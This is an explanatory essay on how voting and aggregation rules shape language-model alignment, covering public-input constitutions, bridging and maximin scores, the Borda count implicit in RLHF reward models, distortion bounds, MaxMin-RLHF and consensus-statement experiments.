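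Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis in 2023 to write a constitution for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 US adults submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. The organisers removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful and irrelevant statements, leaving 275. Participants fell into two groups based on their votes, one nearly twice the size of the other. The statements' scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

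Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the organisers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, which set the cut-off at 0.723. They hoped that a constitution of similar length would be less likely to cause problems in training. That is a sensible engineering reason, but it means the length of a company document partly determined which public principles counted as consensus.

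*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". A majority did support every principle chosen, but majority support was not enough. If two-thirds of participants were in the larger group and all of them agreed with a statement, but only 10% of the smaller group did, overall support would be 70% while the product of the two groups' support would be 0.10. To reach 0.723, a statement needs at least 72.3% support in both groups, since neither group's support can exceed 100%.

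The product protects only the groups that the clustering identifies. Suppose a minority of 5% usually votes with the smaller group but unanimously rejects one principle that everyone else accepts. The minority makes up 15% of that group, so the principle still scores 0.85, well above the cut-off.

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on the company's own, keeping everything else the same. The two did about equally well in language and mathematics, and raters found them similarly helpful. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. This suggests that public principles can work in training, but not that the product is a good way to choose them, because Huang and colleagues did not train a third model on principles chosen by another rule. The choice of rule may also have made little difference, since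 participants mostly agreed with one another. For the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was 75 percentage points.

### Support in the least supportive group

Other projects apply maximin to groups instead of individuals. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used it to draft guidelines for AI assistants, in a project for an OpenAI programme on democratic input. If aᵢⱼ is the share of group j that agrees with statement i, the statement's max-min bridging agreement is

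bᵢ = min(aᵢ₁, aᵢ₂, …, aᵢₙ).

The groups were defined by characteristics such as age, gender, religion, race and political party. Participants discussed an issue on Remesh, an online platform where people write answers and vote on a sample of other people's. A statistical model predicted their votes on the rest. GPT-4 turned the statements with the highest minimums into 30 to 40 draft clauses, and the organisers chose 7 to 15 of them. Experts and the public revised these clauses, and about 1,000 new participants then voted on the result.

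| Topic | Participants in all stages | Recruitment cost | Overall support | Support in the lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | $12,000 | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | $9,651 | 81% | 75% |
| Vaccines | 1,600 | $9,544 | 78% | 72% |

Support for the vaccine policy was lowest among Republicans, while 87% of Democrats supported it. Agreement of 72% on such a divisive subject is impressive. But the minimum helped to select only the first draft, which organisers, experts and other participants then changed, so the formula was only partly responsible for the agreement.

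Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the least agreeable group completely determines the minimum, however small that group is. They therefore propose a weighted average of the groups' support, in which group j has the weight

wⱼ = e^(α(b − aⱼ)) × sⱼ^β.

Here aⱼ is group j's support, b is the lowest support in any group, and sⱼ is group j's share of the population. With α = 0 and β = 1, the formula gives overall support. As α grows, the result moves towards the minimum. If the groups are the three blocs in the worked example, with average ratings divided by ten as their support and β = 1, Q wins until α reaches about 3.2 and R wins after that.

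The formula has the same defect as the variance penalty. Once a group's support exceeds the score by more than 1/α, any further increase in that support lowers the score. With α = 4, R's score falls from 0.534 to 0.532 if bloc B's support for R rises from 0.75 to 0.9.

#### Agreement on objectives

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) asked the public which outcomes and values a chatbot should serve in conversations about mental health, then asked experts to write rules for achieving them. They obtained much higher support by asking about objectives instead of behaviour. Two people who want the same outcome can disagree about how a chatbot should reply because they expect different effects. For example, someone may favour a particular reply to a user in a health crisis because she expects it to save the user's life, but she may be wrong.

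About 600 people in the United States and seven mental health experts took part. Again, GPT-4 drafted candidates from the statements with the highest minimums. The experts revised these, and an objective then needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every demographic group. The three final sets of objectives each had 96% to 98% public support, with a margin of error of 2 points. Support in the least supportive group was 92% to 96%, plus or minus 3 points. An earlier policy on how models should behave in such conversations had 76% support.

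These percentages measure public support for whole sets of objectives. The public did not vote on the experts' rules, which would govern the chatbot's replies. The experts rated how well each rule would serve the objectives, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average was 0.35. Leaving the rules to experts still seems reasonable for mental health, where they know more about the effects of a reply, as long as developers don't present the 96% as support for the chatbot's behaviour.

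#### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a use of the minimum outside AI policy. Between April and July 2024, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders looked for statements they could make together. The organisers counted three sides: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. With only two sides, Palestinian citizens of Israel might have had to join a group they did not fully identify with.

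The minimum suited this setting because it gives each side the same influence, however many of its members attend. The final dialogue, with about 120 participants, produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% agreement on every side, and five messages to people in the region, each with at least 84%. The participants had chosen to work for peace, so these figures are weak evidence of what Israelis and Palestinians in general think.

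### Community Notes and support across viewpoints

The organisers worried that dividing people in too many ways would make the minimum discard good statements. A statement might unite Israelis and Palestinians but fail because the statistical model wrongly predicted low support in one age group. The organisers therefore also considered statements that did well under the formula used by Community Notes, a feature of the social media platform X that lets users add context to posts. Roughly speaking, X displays a note only if people on both sides of politics find it helpful.

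The formula uses a technique called matrix factorisation, which explains a large table of votes with a few numbers for each person and each statement. As Konya and colleagues present it, the model predicts person p's vote on statement s as

v(s, p) ≈ μ + iₚ + iₛ + fₚ · fₛ,

where agreement is 1 and disagreement is −1. The constant μ is the general tendency to agree, and iₚ is how readily this person agrees with anything. The factors fₚ and fₛ are the positions of the person and the statement on the main line of division, so their product is large and positive when both are far towards the same end. What remains is iₛ, the support for the statement that viewpoint doesn't explain. The computer adjusts all these numbers to fit the votes, with a penalty that discourages extreme values, and Community Notes ranks by iₛ.

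Suppose we ignore that penalty, set μ and iₚ to 0, and put everyone at either 1 or −1. If one side unanimously supports a statement and the other unanimously rejects it, the model fits these votes exactly with fₛ = 1 and iₛ = 0, so the statement gets no credit, even if its supporters outnumber its opponents ten to one. If both sides unanimously support it, fₛ is 0 and iₛ is 1.

Nobody has to define the groups in advance, which is an advantage over the minimum. But the model captures only the divisions its factors represent. If a small group objects for reasons unrelated to the main division, the model treats that group's votes much like noise.

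### When the formulas disagree

Suppose 90% of one group and 50% of another support a statement, while 65% of each group support a rival.

| Score | 90% and 50% | 65% and 65% | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.45 | 0.42 | 90% and 50% |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.65 | 65% and 65% |
| Community Notes (simplified) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 90% and 50% |

The product depends on proportional changes in each group's support. Moving from the first statement to the rival multiplies the second group's support by 1.3 and the first group's by 0.72, so the score falls to 0.94 of its previous value. The minimum is unaffected by the first group's loss because that group's support is never the lower of the two.

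Such conflicts may be uncommon in practice. Dong and colleagues analysed four Polis conversations and found that the minimum and the product ranked statements very similarly. This similarity matters less to a developer choosing a single guidepost, because one conflict at the top of the ranking is enough to change the result.

### Who draws the groups

In the worked example, the winner depends more on how people are grouped than on the formula. If each bloc is a group, R wins under the rule that maximizes the lowest group average. If the one member of bloc C joins bloc B, their combined average for Q is (3 × 8 + 2) / 4 = 6.5, and Q wins.

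| Groups | P | Q | R | S | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separate | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | R |
| A separate, B and C together | 1.5 | 6.5 | 5 | 4.75 | Q |

The winner under the product switches in the same way, even though nobody's rating has changed. With ratings divided by ten, R beats Q by 0.225 to 0.128 when there are three groups, and Q beats R by 0.52 to 0.40 when there are two. When bloc C is its own group, its one member has as much influence as the six members of bloc A. Merging bloc C with bloc B makes her strong objection to Q almost disappear.

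An analyst who clusters people by their votes still has to decide how many groups to look for, and the groups depend on which statements people voted on. If most statements concern politics, the clusters will probably be political, even if people disagree more deeply about how a chatbot should discuss religion.

Comparing demographic groups can also miss disagreements that don't follow demographic lines. Suppose a quarter of the population strongly objects to a guideline, and the objectors are spread evenly across every age, gender, race and party. Each demographic group then shows 75% support, so the minimum across groups is also 75%. If clustering identified the objectors as a group, that group's support would be close to 0. A developer who reports support "across demographic groups" may therefore still have a large, unhappy minority.

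### Many small groups

Adding more groups makes the minimum less reliable. Suppose exactly 75% of every group supports a policy, and a survey reaches 100 people in each. Each group's result has a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points, so some results will be too high and others too low, and the minimum is the lowest of them. With 19 separate groups, the number in the 2023 project's final results, the minimum would average about 67%. With only 25 people in each group, it would average below 60%.

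The effect in that project was probably smaller, because its groups overlapped (each person has an age, a gender and a party) and many contained far more than 100 people. Konya and colleagues also made sure that every group in the final vote had at least 100. Some of the differences were certainly too large to be due to chance. For example, 80% of men and 70% of women supported the medical policy, with roughly 500 people in each group.

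Sampling error is a greater problem at the earlier stage, when the minimum is used to select statements. In one dialogue with 273 people, the three age groups had between 82 and 107 members. Each person voted on only a small fraction of the statements, so the figures also depended on predicted votes. A single estimate that is too low by chance can easily exclude a good statement.

The product does not have this downward bias. If the groups are separate and each group's estimate is right on average, the product is also right on average, though it becomes less precise as the groups get smaller.

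### Do these rules favour vague or bland statements?

A statement might win broad support because people read it differently. "The AI should be fair" could appeal both to someone who wants equal treatment and to someone who wants extra help for disadvantaged users. Rules that reward agreement across groups would then tend to select statements that leave this disagreement unresolved.

Dong and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how differently people would apply a statement. Raters judge whether the statement permits or prohibits each of a series of concrete cases. If x is the average judgement on a case, from 0 for prohibited to 1 for permitted, disagreement is 4x(1 − x). This is 0 when everyone gives the same clear answer and 1 when opinion is evenly split. A statement's ambiguity is its average disagreement across the cases.

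Language models wrote most of the cases and acted as the raters. To check this method, the researchers asked people to apply 20 university speech policies to real controversies. The models' and people's rankings of the policies by ambiguity correlated only moderately (0.48).

The researchers then examined one Polis conversation about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. In none of the four did more ambiguous statements consistently have higher minimum support across the two opinion groups, as they should if ambiguity helps to win broad support. In the energy conversation, ambiguous statements tended to do slightly worse. The researchers also looked at British discussions in which participants rated machine-written consensus statements. As ambiguity increased, fewer people strongly agreed and more were neutral or agreed only slightly, but the share who disagreed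 hardly changed.

This is useful evidence against the idea that vagueness wins support from opponents. It is not conclusive, because the study did not account for differences such as statement length, and the Polis statements were machine translations. Participants may also prefer statements that explain clearly what would happen.

However, a measure of ambiguity would not identify statements that are bland but clear. One proposal in Anthropic's consultation was that the AI should never sexually harass users. Few people would disagree about what that means or object to it, but it doesn't settle any dispute about how a chatbot should behave.

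Konya and colleagues say that people usually find it easier to agree on abstract or inoffensive statements than on specific ones, and the 2023 guidelines offer some support for this. In the vaccine policy, 94% of participants supported always suggesting that users consult a medical professional, but only 64% supported a more detailed clause on how to present evidence when medical opinion is divided. The same tendency may partly explain the high support for objectives in *Chain of Alignment*, since an objective leaves open what the chatbot should do.

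Specific statements can still win broad agreement. The peacebuilders' first choice among their demands to world leaders was an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages, which at least 92% of each side supported. But the statements with the most agreement are not always the ones participants consider most important. Of the five messages to people in the region, the call to end occupation and settlement expansion had the lowest minimum support, at 84%, yet it came second under instant runoff when participants ranked the messages. Keeping only the four messages with the highest minimum support would have excluded it.

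Konya and colleagues suggest developing an automatic measure of how concrete a statement is and combining it with the level of agreement. A developer choosing guidelines for a chatbot could also compare the model's answers with and without each proposed principle, and consider dropping principles that don't change the answers.

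## Which rule does training on human feedback already apply?

Each public-input project had to choose a formula, but in standard RLHF one is already built into the training. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A developer fits one reward model to everybody's choices, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Because the reward model gives each answer a single score, fitting it combines the choices of annotators who disagree. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* therefore describes the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises, as an implicit aggregation rule. Under simple conditions, that rule is the Borda count.

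### From comparisons to a single score

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each answer x a score r(x) and assumes that a person's choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores:

Pr(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it a 95% chance.

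To fit the model, the developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. These scores minimize the sum of log(1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))) over every comparison in which someone preferred x to y. In practice a neural network computes the scores, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

The formula has no term for the annotator. If 70% of choices favour x, 70% of annotators may firmly prefer x, or all of them may lean slightly towards it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context".

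If the ten evaluators in the worked example compare all six pairs of candidates, and a tie counts as half a choice for each side, the best-fitting scores are about 1.20 for P, 1.09 for Q, 0.77 for R and 0 for S. S's score can be set at 0 because only differences between scores matter.

| Comparison | Share of evaluators | Share predicted by the scores |
|---|---|---|
| P over Q | 70% | 53% |
| P over R | 60% | 60% |
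| P over S | 60% | 77% |
| Q over R | 60% | 58% |
| Q over S | 90% | 75% |
| R over S | 70% | 68% |

Some of these predictions are poor, but each candidate's errors cancel out. P's three actual shares add up to 190%, and so do its three predicted shares. This always happens at the best fit, because if a candidate won more often than its score predicted, raising the score would improve the fit. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the scores must rank candidates by their total wins, as the Borda count does.

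Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the result for preference data with hidden context. They assume unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can give any answer any score. They also add a small penalty for extreme scores, since an answer that won every comparison would otherwise have no finite best score.

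### What the Borda count does with the example

The Borda totals are 19 for P, 18 for Q, 15 for R and 8 for S, so P wins by one point.

The count measures how strongly a person prefers one candidate to another by the number of places between them in that person's ranking. Each member of bloc A ranks P one place above Q, which gives P six points in total, and the member of bloc C adds one more. Each of the three members of bloc B ranks Q two places above P, which gives Q six points. Bloc B's seven-point difference in ratings therefore counts only twice as much as bloc A's two-point difference.

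Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda count favours answers acceptable to many people, and they mention the classic complaint that it rewards blandness. Neither description fits this result, since P is the most divisive of the four candidates.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the loss of information with a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income American students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which saves most users a little time but may leave poorer students unable to afford university. Choosing the answer with the highest average benefit would favour mentioning the grant. The fitted scores rank answers by average benefit if people's deviations from the average follow the same random distribution for every answer, but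 no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If two members of bloc B say they prefer Q to R, Q's total rises to 20 and Q beats P, so a principle they rate at 8 replaces one they rate at 1.

Many developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label, which changes the rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting the model to such labels produces the Copeland ranking, which counts how many rivals each candidate beats. P beats three, Q two, R one and S none. Q's victory over S by nine to one then counts no more than P's by six to four.

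The last stage of training can turn a narrow lead into a large one. It rewards high scores but penalises the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. If the original model gives each of the four candidates equally often, the ideal trained model gives each one with probability proportional to e^(kr), where r is the candidate's score and k measures how strongly training favours high scores. With k = 1, the model gives P 35% of the time and Q 31%. With k = 10, the figures are 74% and 25%.

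Wojtowicz and colleagues find another voting rule in the same procedure. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, that annotators choose without noise, and that each annotator has the same influence on every question. Under these assumptions, training on pooled choices gives each person the same expected benefit as they would get if a randomly chosen person decided. In the worked example, a model that answered the six pairwise questions with the predicted probabilities would choose P 1.9 times on average, as often as a randomly drawn evaluator would.

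This random rule, which applies when the model chooses answers according to the predicted probabilities, gives nobody a reason to lie. People do have a reason to lie under the Borda count, which applies when the model always gives the answer with the highest score. Stronger optimisation therefore gives them more reason to exaggerate their preferences.

### Adding a copy of the losing candidate

Adding an exact copy of a candidate can change the result of a Borda count, even if that candidate has no chance of winning, like the last-placed S.

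| Borda points | P | Q | R | S | Copy of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four candidates | 19 | 18 | 15 | 8 | – |
| With the copy | 25 | 27 | 22 | 13 | 13 |

The winner changes from P to Q, although nobody has changed their mind. Bloc B ranks S between Q and P, so the copy widens the gap between them from two places to three. Q also beats the copy by nine to one, while P beats it by only six to four.

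Near-duplicates are common among chatbot answers, and their number depends on how the developer sampled them, so a copy can appear without anyone adding it on purpose. Showing annotators S twice as often as the other candidates has the same effect as adding the copy. The choice of answers to compare is therefore part of the voting rule, and a developer should report it with the results.

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices between two anonymous chatbots. The site deliberately shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) warn that the ranking can be very sensitive to how the site pairs chatbots.

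Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that several of them helped develop. It weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other candidate. Two copies of S would split one weight between them, and P would lead again. The remedy depends on how the developer measures closeness. A measure based on wording might treat "mention the risks" and "don't mention the risks" as near-copies, though they recommend opposite things.

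### Unanimous preferences that training can reverse

With unrestricted scores, an answer that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher score, because the Borda count has this property. Real reward models cannot score every answer separately, since they have to generalise to new ones. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest such model, in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. They proved that standard ways of fitting the weights, including Bradley–Terry, can violate two conditions:

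- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers x to y, x should score higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's preferences form a consistent ranking that the model is able to represent, the scores should reproduce it.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the first failure with a small example. It needs only one evaluator, if the developer limits the total size of the weights. Suppose she compares three answers, and values a unit of detail at 0.5 and a unit of warmth at 1. The first answer has one more unit of detail than the second. The third has 0.01 units less detail than the second but 0.01 units more warmth, so she slightly prefers the third to the second.

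Two of her three comparisons involve the first answer and depend almost entirely on detail. The best fit therefore gives nearly all the available weight to detail, and it scores the second answer above the third. She preferred the third, but correcting this small error would make the larger comparisons fit worse. When several people disagree, the weights need no explicit limit because the conflicting choices keep them small.

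A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomial reward models of any fixed degree and for some small neural networks. They also prove that, under further assumptions, it holds when the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the compared answers always differ by the same amount. Majority consistency can fail even then. Real comparisons are unlikely to be so evenly spread, but the result suggests that developers could reduce Pareto failures by choosing comparisons more carefully.

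These proofs show that failures are possible, but not how often they occur. Unanimity is also rare among hundreds of annotators, but Hollender and Kraiczy consider it more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A response could then earn a higher reward than another response that is better on all three.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) assumes that a ranking based on human feedback should agree with both unanimous and majority preferences. The first requirement is hard to dispute, but the second requires a developer to rank P over Q in the worked example, which critics of majority rule reject. Even unrestricted scores fail the second requirement, because adding the copy of S puts Q ahead of P although P still beats every rival by majority vote.

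Ge and colleagues also designed a rule, based on Copeland's, that meets both conditions in their model. It cannot rely on majority preferences alone, because they proved that any rule that does will sometimes reverse a unanimous preference.

### How far average satisfaction can fall

Someone who rejects majority rule may care more about average satisfaction, or utility. Gölz and colleagues measure how badly a training method can do by that standard. They define its distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means the method may deliver only half the average utility that was possible.

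They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model based on that person's own utilities. A constant, β, sets how reliably people choose the option they prefer. At β = 5, someone with a utility of 1 for one option and 0 for the other picks the first about 99% of the time.

If each person makes only one comparison and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

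(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so no rule can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average utility. The proof uses a population whose comparisons don't show which option is better. In it, 4.8% of people have a utility of 1 for option a and 0 for everything else, while the other 95.2% have a utility of 0 for a and 0.02 for each other option. The minority nearly always chooses a, but the majority cares so little that it chooses against a only 52.5% of the time. Every comparison therefore splits evenly, although a has an average utility of 0.048 and each other option has 0.019.

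The Borda count's distortion is at most the square of the same expression, or about 6.4 at β = 5. Its true worst case could be lower, but it is always worse than that of the best possible rule.

RLHF can do much worse when it must keep the language model close to its original behaviour. In one example, annotators mostly compare answers a and b with a third answer, c, which the original model almost never gives. A large majority likes c best and gets some benefit from a, while a tiny minority likes only b. The scores of a and b depend almost entirely on comparisons with c, and the minority's strong support gives b a slightly higher score. Training cannot make c common enough to matter, so it favours b over a, although a is far better on average. In such cases the distortion grows exponentially with β. If the developer doesn't draw the two answers in a pair independently, the distortion may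 have no limit.

Gölz and colleagues construct these worst cases to be extreme. But the mismatch behind the last example is plausible, since developers may collect comparisons of one model's answers and then train a different model on them.

### Following pairwise majorities

Nash learning from human feedback compares answers in pairs instead of giving each a single score. It estimates what share of people prefer one answer to the other, then looks for a way of responding that no alternative beats more than half the time. In practice, the language model trains against answers from versions of itself.

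For a fixed list of candidates, and without a penalty for changing the original model, the result is a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities that does at least as well as any other in an average pairwise vote. A Condorcet winner gets all the probability if there is one, so the lottery selects P in the worked example, with or without the copy of S. In the majority cycle over drug-dose questions, where each option beat one rival by two to one, each gets a probability of one third. Exact copies cannot shift probability between different answers, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, no matter how small the differences are.

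Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person, no rule can guarantee lower distortion than this method. The same guarantee holds when training has to keep the model close to the original, if the result is compared with the best model that stays equally close. This makes it a stronger choice than standard RLHF for a developer who has only pairwise data and cares about the average.

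The guarantee limits the worst case but does not always ensure the best average. In the worked example, the method selects P, which averages 6.6, over Q, which averages 7.4. It also treats minorities as majority rule does, so bloc B gets a principle it rates at 1. Researchers call the method's objective "maximin", but the minimum is taken over rivals rather than people, as in the Simpson–Kramer rule.

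### Raising the least satisfied group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin to groups of people during training. The paper first proves that a single reward model must serve some groups badly. The lower bound on the harm to a group rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the population shrinks.

Their method estimates the groups from the data:

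1. The developer chooses a number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. Each annotator joins the group whose reward model best predicts his or her choices.
3. Each reward model trains again on the choices of its own annotators, and the last two steps repeat until the groups settle.
4. During each round of language-model training, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the model to raise it.

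Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, a small language model, using film reviews. They simulated an 80% majority that wanted positive reviews and a 20% minority that wanted short ones. Standard RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy test, because a single review can satisfy both groups.

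Later experiments used Tulu2-7B, a larger model, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. Each experiment mixed two groups with different preferences. The clustering step sorted all users correctly after four rounds. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, this fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

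GPT-4 also judged how often each trained model's answers beat those of the original model, from the point of view of each group.

| Training | Experiment 1 (first / second group) | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

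The second row is a fairer comparison for MaxMin-RLHF than the ten-to-one models, over which its gains look large, because it appears to have learned from groups of equal size. Its advantage over the second row is between 1 and 8 percentage points. With only 50 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could explain most of that advantage. The experiments show that the method can work on simulated groups, but they involve no human annotators and are weak evidence that it beats a balanced dataset.

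*MPO* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, argues that the method is hard to use in practice because balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and using several reward models with reinforcement learning requires a lot of computing power.

A more basic difficulty is deciding which group is worst off. Maximin needs score levels that mean the same thing for every group, but comparisons determine only the differences between a group's scores. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores would fit its choices equally well but could change which group is worst off, and therefore which answer wins. A developer must set a common zero for the groups, perhaps by treating the original model's answers as equally good for everyone, and cannot use the comparisons to check whether that is right.

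Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to find the model that gives the greatest total benefit while keeping each person's or group's losses within a chosen limit. Maximin is the special case that protects the worst-off person as far as possible, and other limits are less strict. In the worked example, if every rating had to be at least 2, Q would have the highest average of the remaining candidates. A minimum of 3 would rule out Q and select R. This approach requires an estimate of each person's or group's preferences, which pooled training data does not provide.

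### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can also keep several reward models and postpone the choice between them. Halpern and colleagues describe "pairwise-calibrated" ensembles, which some of them proposed in 2025. The developer fits a small set of weighted reward models so that, for any two answers, the total weight of the models that score the first higher matches the share of people who prefer it. In the worked example, three models that rank answers as the blocs do, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, would reproduce every pairwise result. For instance, the models for blocs A and C score P above Q, and their weights add up to 70%, the share of people who prefer P.

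An ensemble doesn't require sorting annotators into groups first, and each model in it has a consistent ranking even when majority preferences form a cycle. A developer could show users one answer from each model, use the model closest to a user's stated preferences, or pick a model at random for each reply. But if everyone must share a single standard, the developer still needs a rule for combining the models' rankings.

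Siththaranjan and colleagues preserve some disagreement within one reward model by having it predict a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested this on data from annotators who had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without giving the model labels for which criterion each judgment used. They also measured how often reward models scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

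A standard reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts. When the researchers instead judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores, the best version preferred the harmful answer for 13%. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Judging answers by their lowest scores works like a softened minimum, since a very helpful but dangerous answer has some very low predicted scores. The test covered only reward models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on these scores would behave.

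### What one comparison per person cannot show

Most of these alternatives need more information than standard comparisons provide. Suppose that each person makes one choice between answers X and Y, and the result is 50% each. At least three different populations could produce it:

| Population | Ratings of X | Ratings of Y | Maximin selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | All 6 | All 6 | Either |
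| Split over X | Half 10, half 2 | All 6 | Y |
| Split over Y | All 6 | Half 10, half 2 | X |

More annotators would only measure the 50% more precisely. The Nash product has the same difficulty, since it also prefers the answer that everyone rates at 6. Halpern and colleagues report that this limit holds even in simple models where people's preferences are linear in an answer's features. A developer needs some measure of how strongly people feel to apply a rule that favours an answer most people accept over one that only some people love.

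Two comparisons per person can reportedly be enough, under mild conditions, to identify which types of people make up the population and in what proportions. For example, asking the same question twice can distinguish between two populations that both split 50/50 overall. If people are indifferent and choose at random each time, about half will change their answer. If half strongly prefer one option and half the other, nearly everyone will give the same answer twice.

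People may remember their first choice and repeat it, so asking them to compare a different pair of responses is often more useful. Careless annotators make inconsistent choices that look like indifference. The developer must also record which choices came from the same person, because standard training doesn't use this information even when the data includes it.

Under certain assumptions, asking people to choose the best of three answers can provide nearly complete information about the mix of preferences. Response times can help without extra questions, since a quick choice may indicate a strong preference. But a quick choice may also come from a short answer or an impatient annotator, so a developer would need to check response times against direct ratings before using them to decide who is worst off.

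## What happened when the rules were tried on real people's judgements?

The rules may disagree less often on real judgements than on the invented ratings in the worked example. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) searched three existing datasets for cases where adding people's benefits leads to a different choice than multiplying them, as the Nash product does. They found 1,521 such conflicts among 98,694 cases in a collection of values that bear on moral dilemmas (1.5%), 89 among 12,600 in data from the Moral Machine (0.7%) and 3 among 291 in a third dataset (1%). With random numbers from 1 to 101, the two rules conflicted about 17% of the time.

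Moore and colleagues call these ballpark figures because the rate depends heavily on how the numbers are distributed. Majority rule and maximin have less in common, so they probably conflict more often. Still, if conflicts are rare, an experiment with ordinary questions may find no difference between two rules that would treat a hard case very differently.

### Consensus statements for small groups

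Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) compared the average, the Nash product and maximin on people's own opinions in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom for training and testing, in groups of four or five. Each group saw a political question, such as whether to lower the speed limit, and each member wrote a short opinion. A language model drafted 16 statements that the group might accept. A reward model predicted how far each member would agree with each draft, and a formula combined these predictions to select one. Members rated the selected statements on a seven-point scale.

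The choice of formula did not reliably change a group's average rating or the rating from its least satisfied member. Bakker and colleagues point out that selecting by the average had already raised both the average and the lowest ratings, compared with simpler systems.

The formula could also make little difference because the drafts all came from a model designed to suit the whole group. Choosing the best of 16 drafts by average predicted agreement improved people's ratings only slightly over taking a single draft (a regression coefficient of 0.12), while fine-tuning the model on well-written examples had a much larger effect (0.40). Changing the selection rule is therefore unlikely to matter much.

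Another reason may be that the reward model learned only which of two statements each person preferred. Such comparisons can't show who is least satisfied, a problem that also applies to the groups in *MaxMin-RLHF*. The maximin version may therefore sometimes have protected someone who wasn't the least satisfied.

In this experiment, whose opinions the model received mattered more than which formula combined the predictions. In groups of five, the researchers sometimes withheld one or two members' opinions from the model without telling anyone. Those members agreed with the resulting statement less than the others did, by 0.47 points on average (interval 0.21 to 0.73). They rated its quality about the same, so they seem to have objected to its content rather than its style.

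These groups were small, and about half of their discussions began with everyone on the same side. The researchers had also removed questions likely to attract extremist views. In 41% of the cases where a question did divide a group, the system found a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. We can therefore learn little from the null result about choosing between principles as divisive as P and R.

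### The Habermas Machine

Tessler and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, presented the Habermas Machine in *Science* in 2024. It also drafts statements from a group's opinions, but it selects them by voting. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, describe the procedure:

1. A language model drafts 16 statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The Schulze voting rule selects a winner from these predicted rankings.
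2. The system repeats this process until it has four winning statements.
3. The members rank the four statements themselves, and the Schulze rule selects the group's statement.

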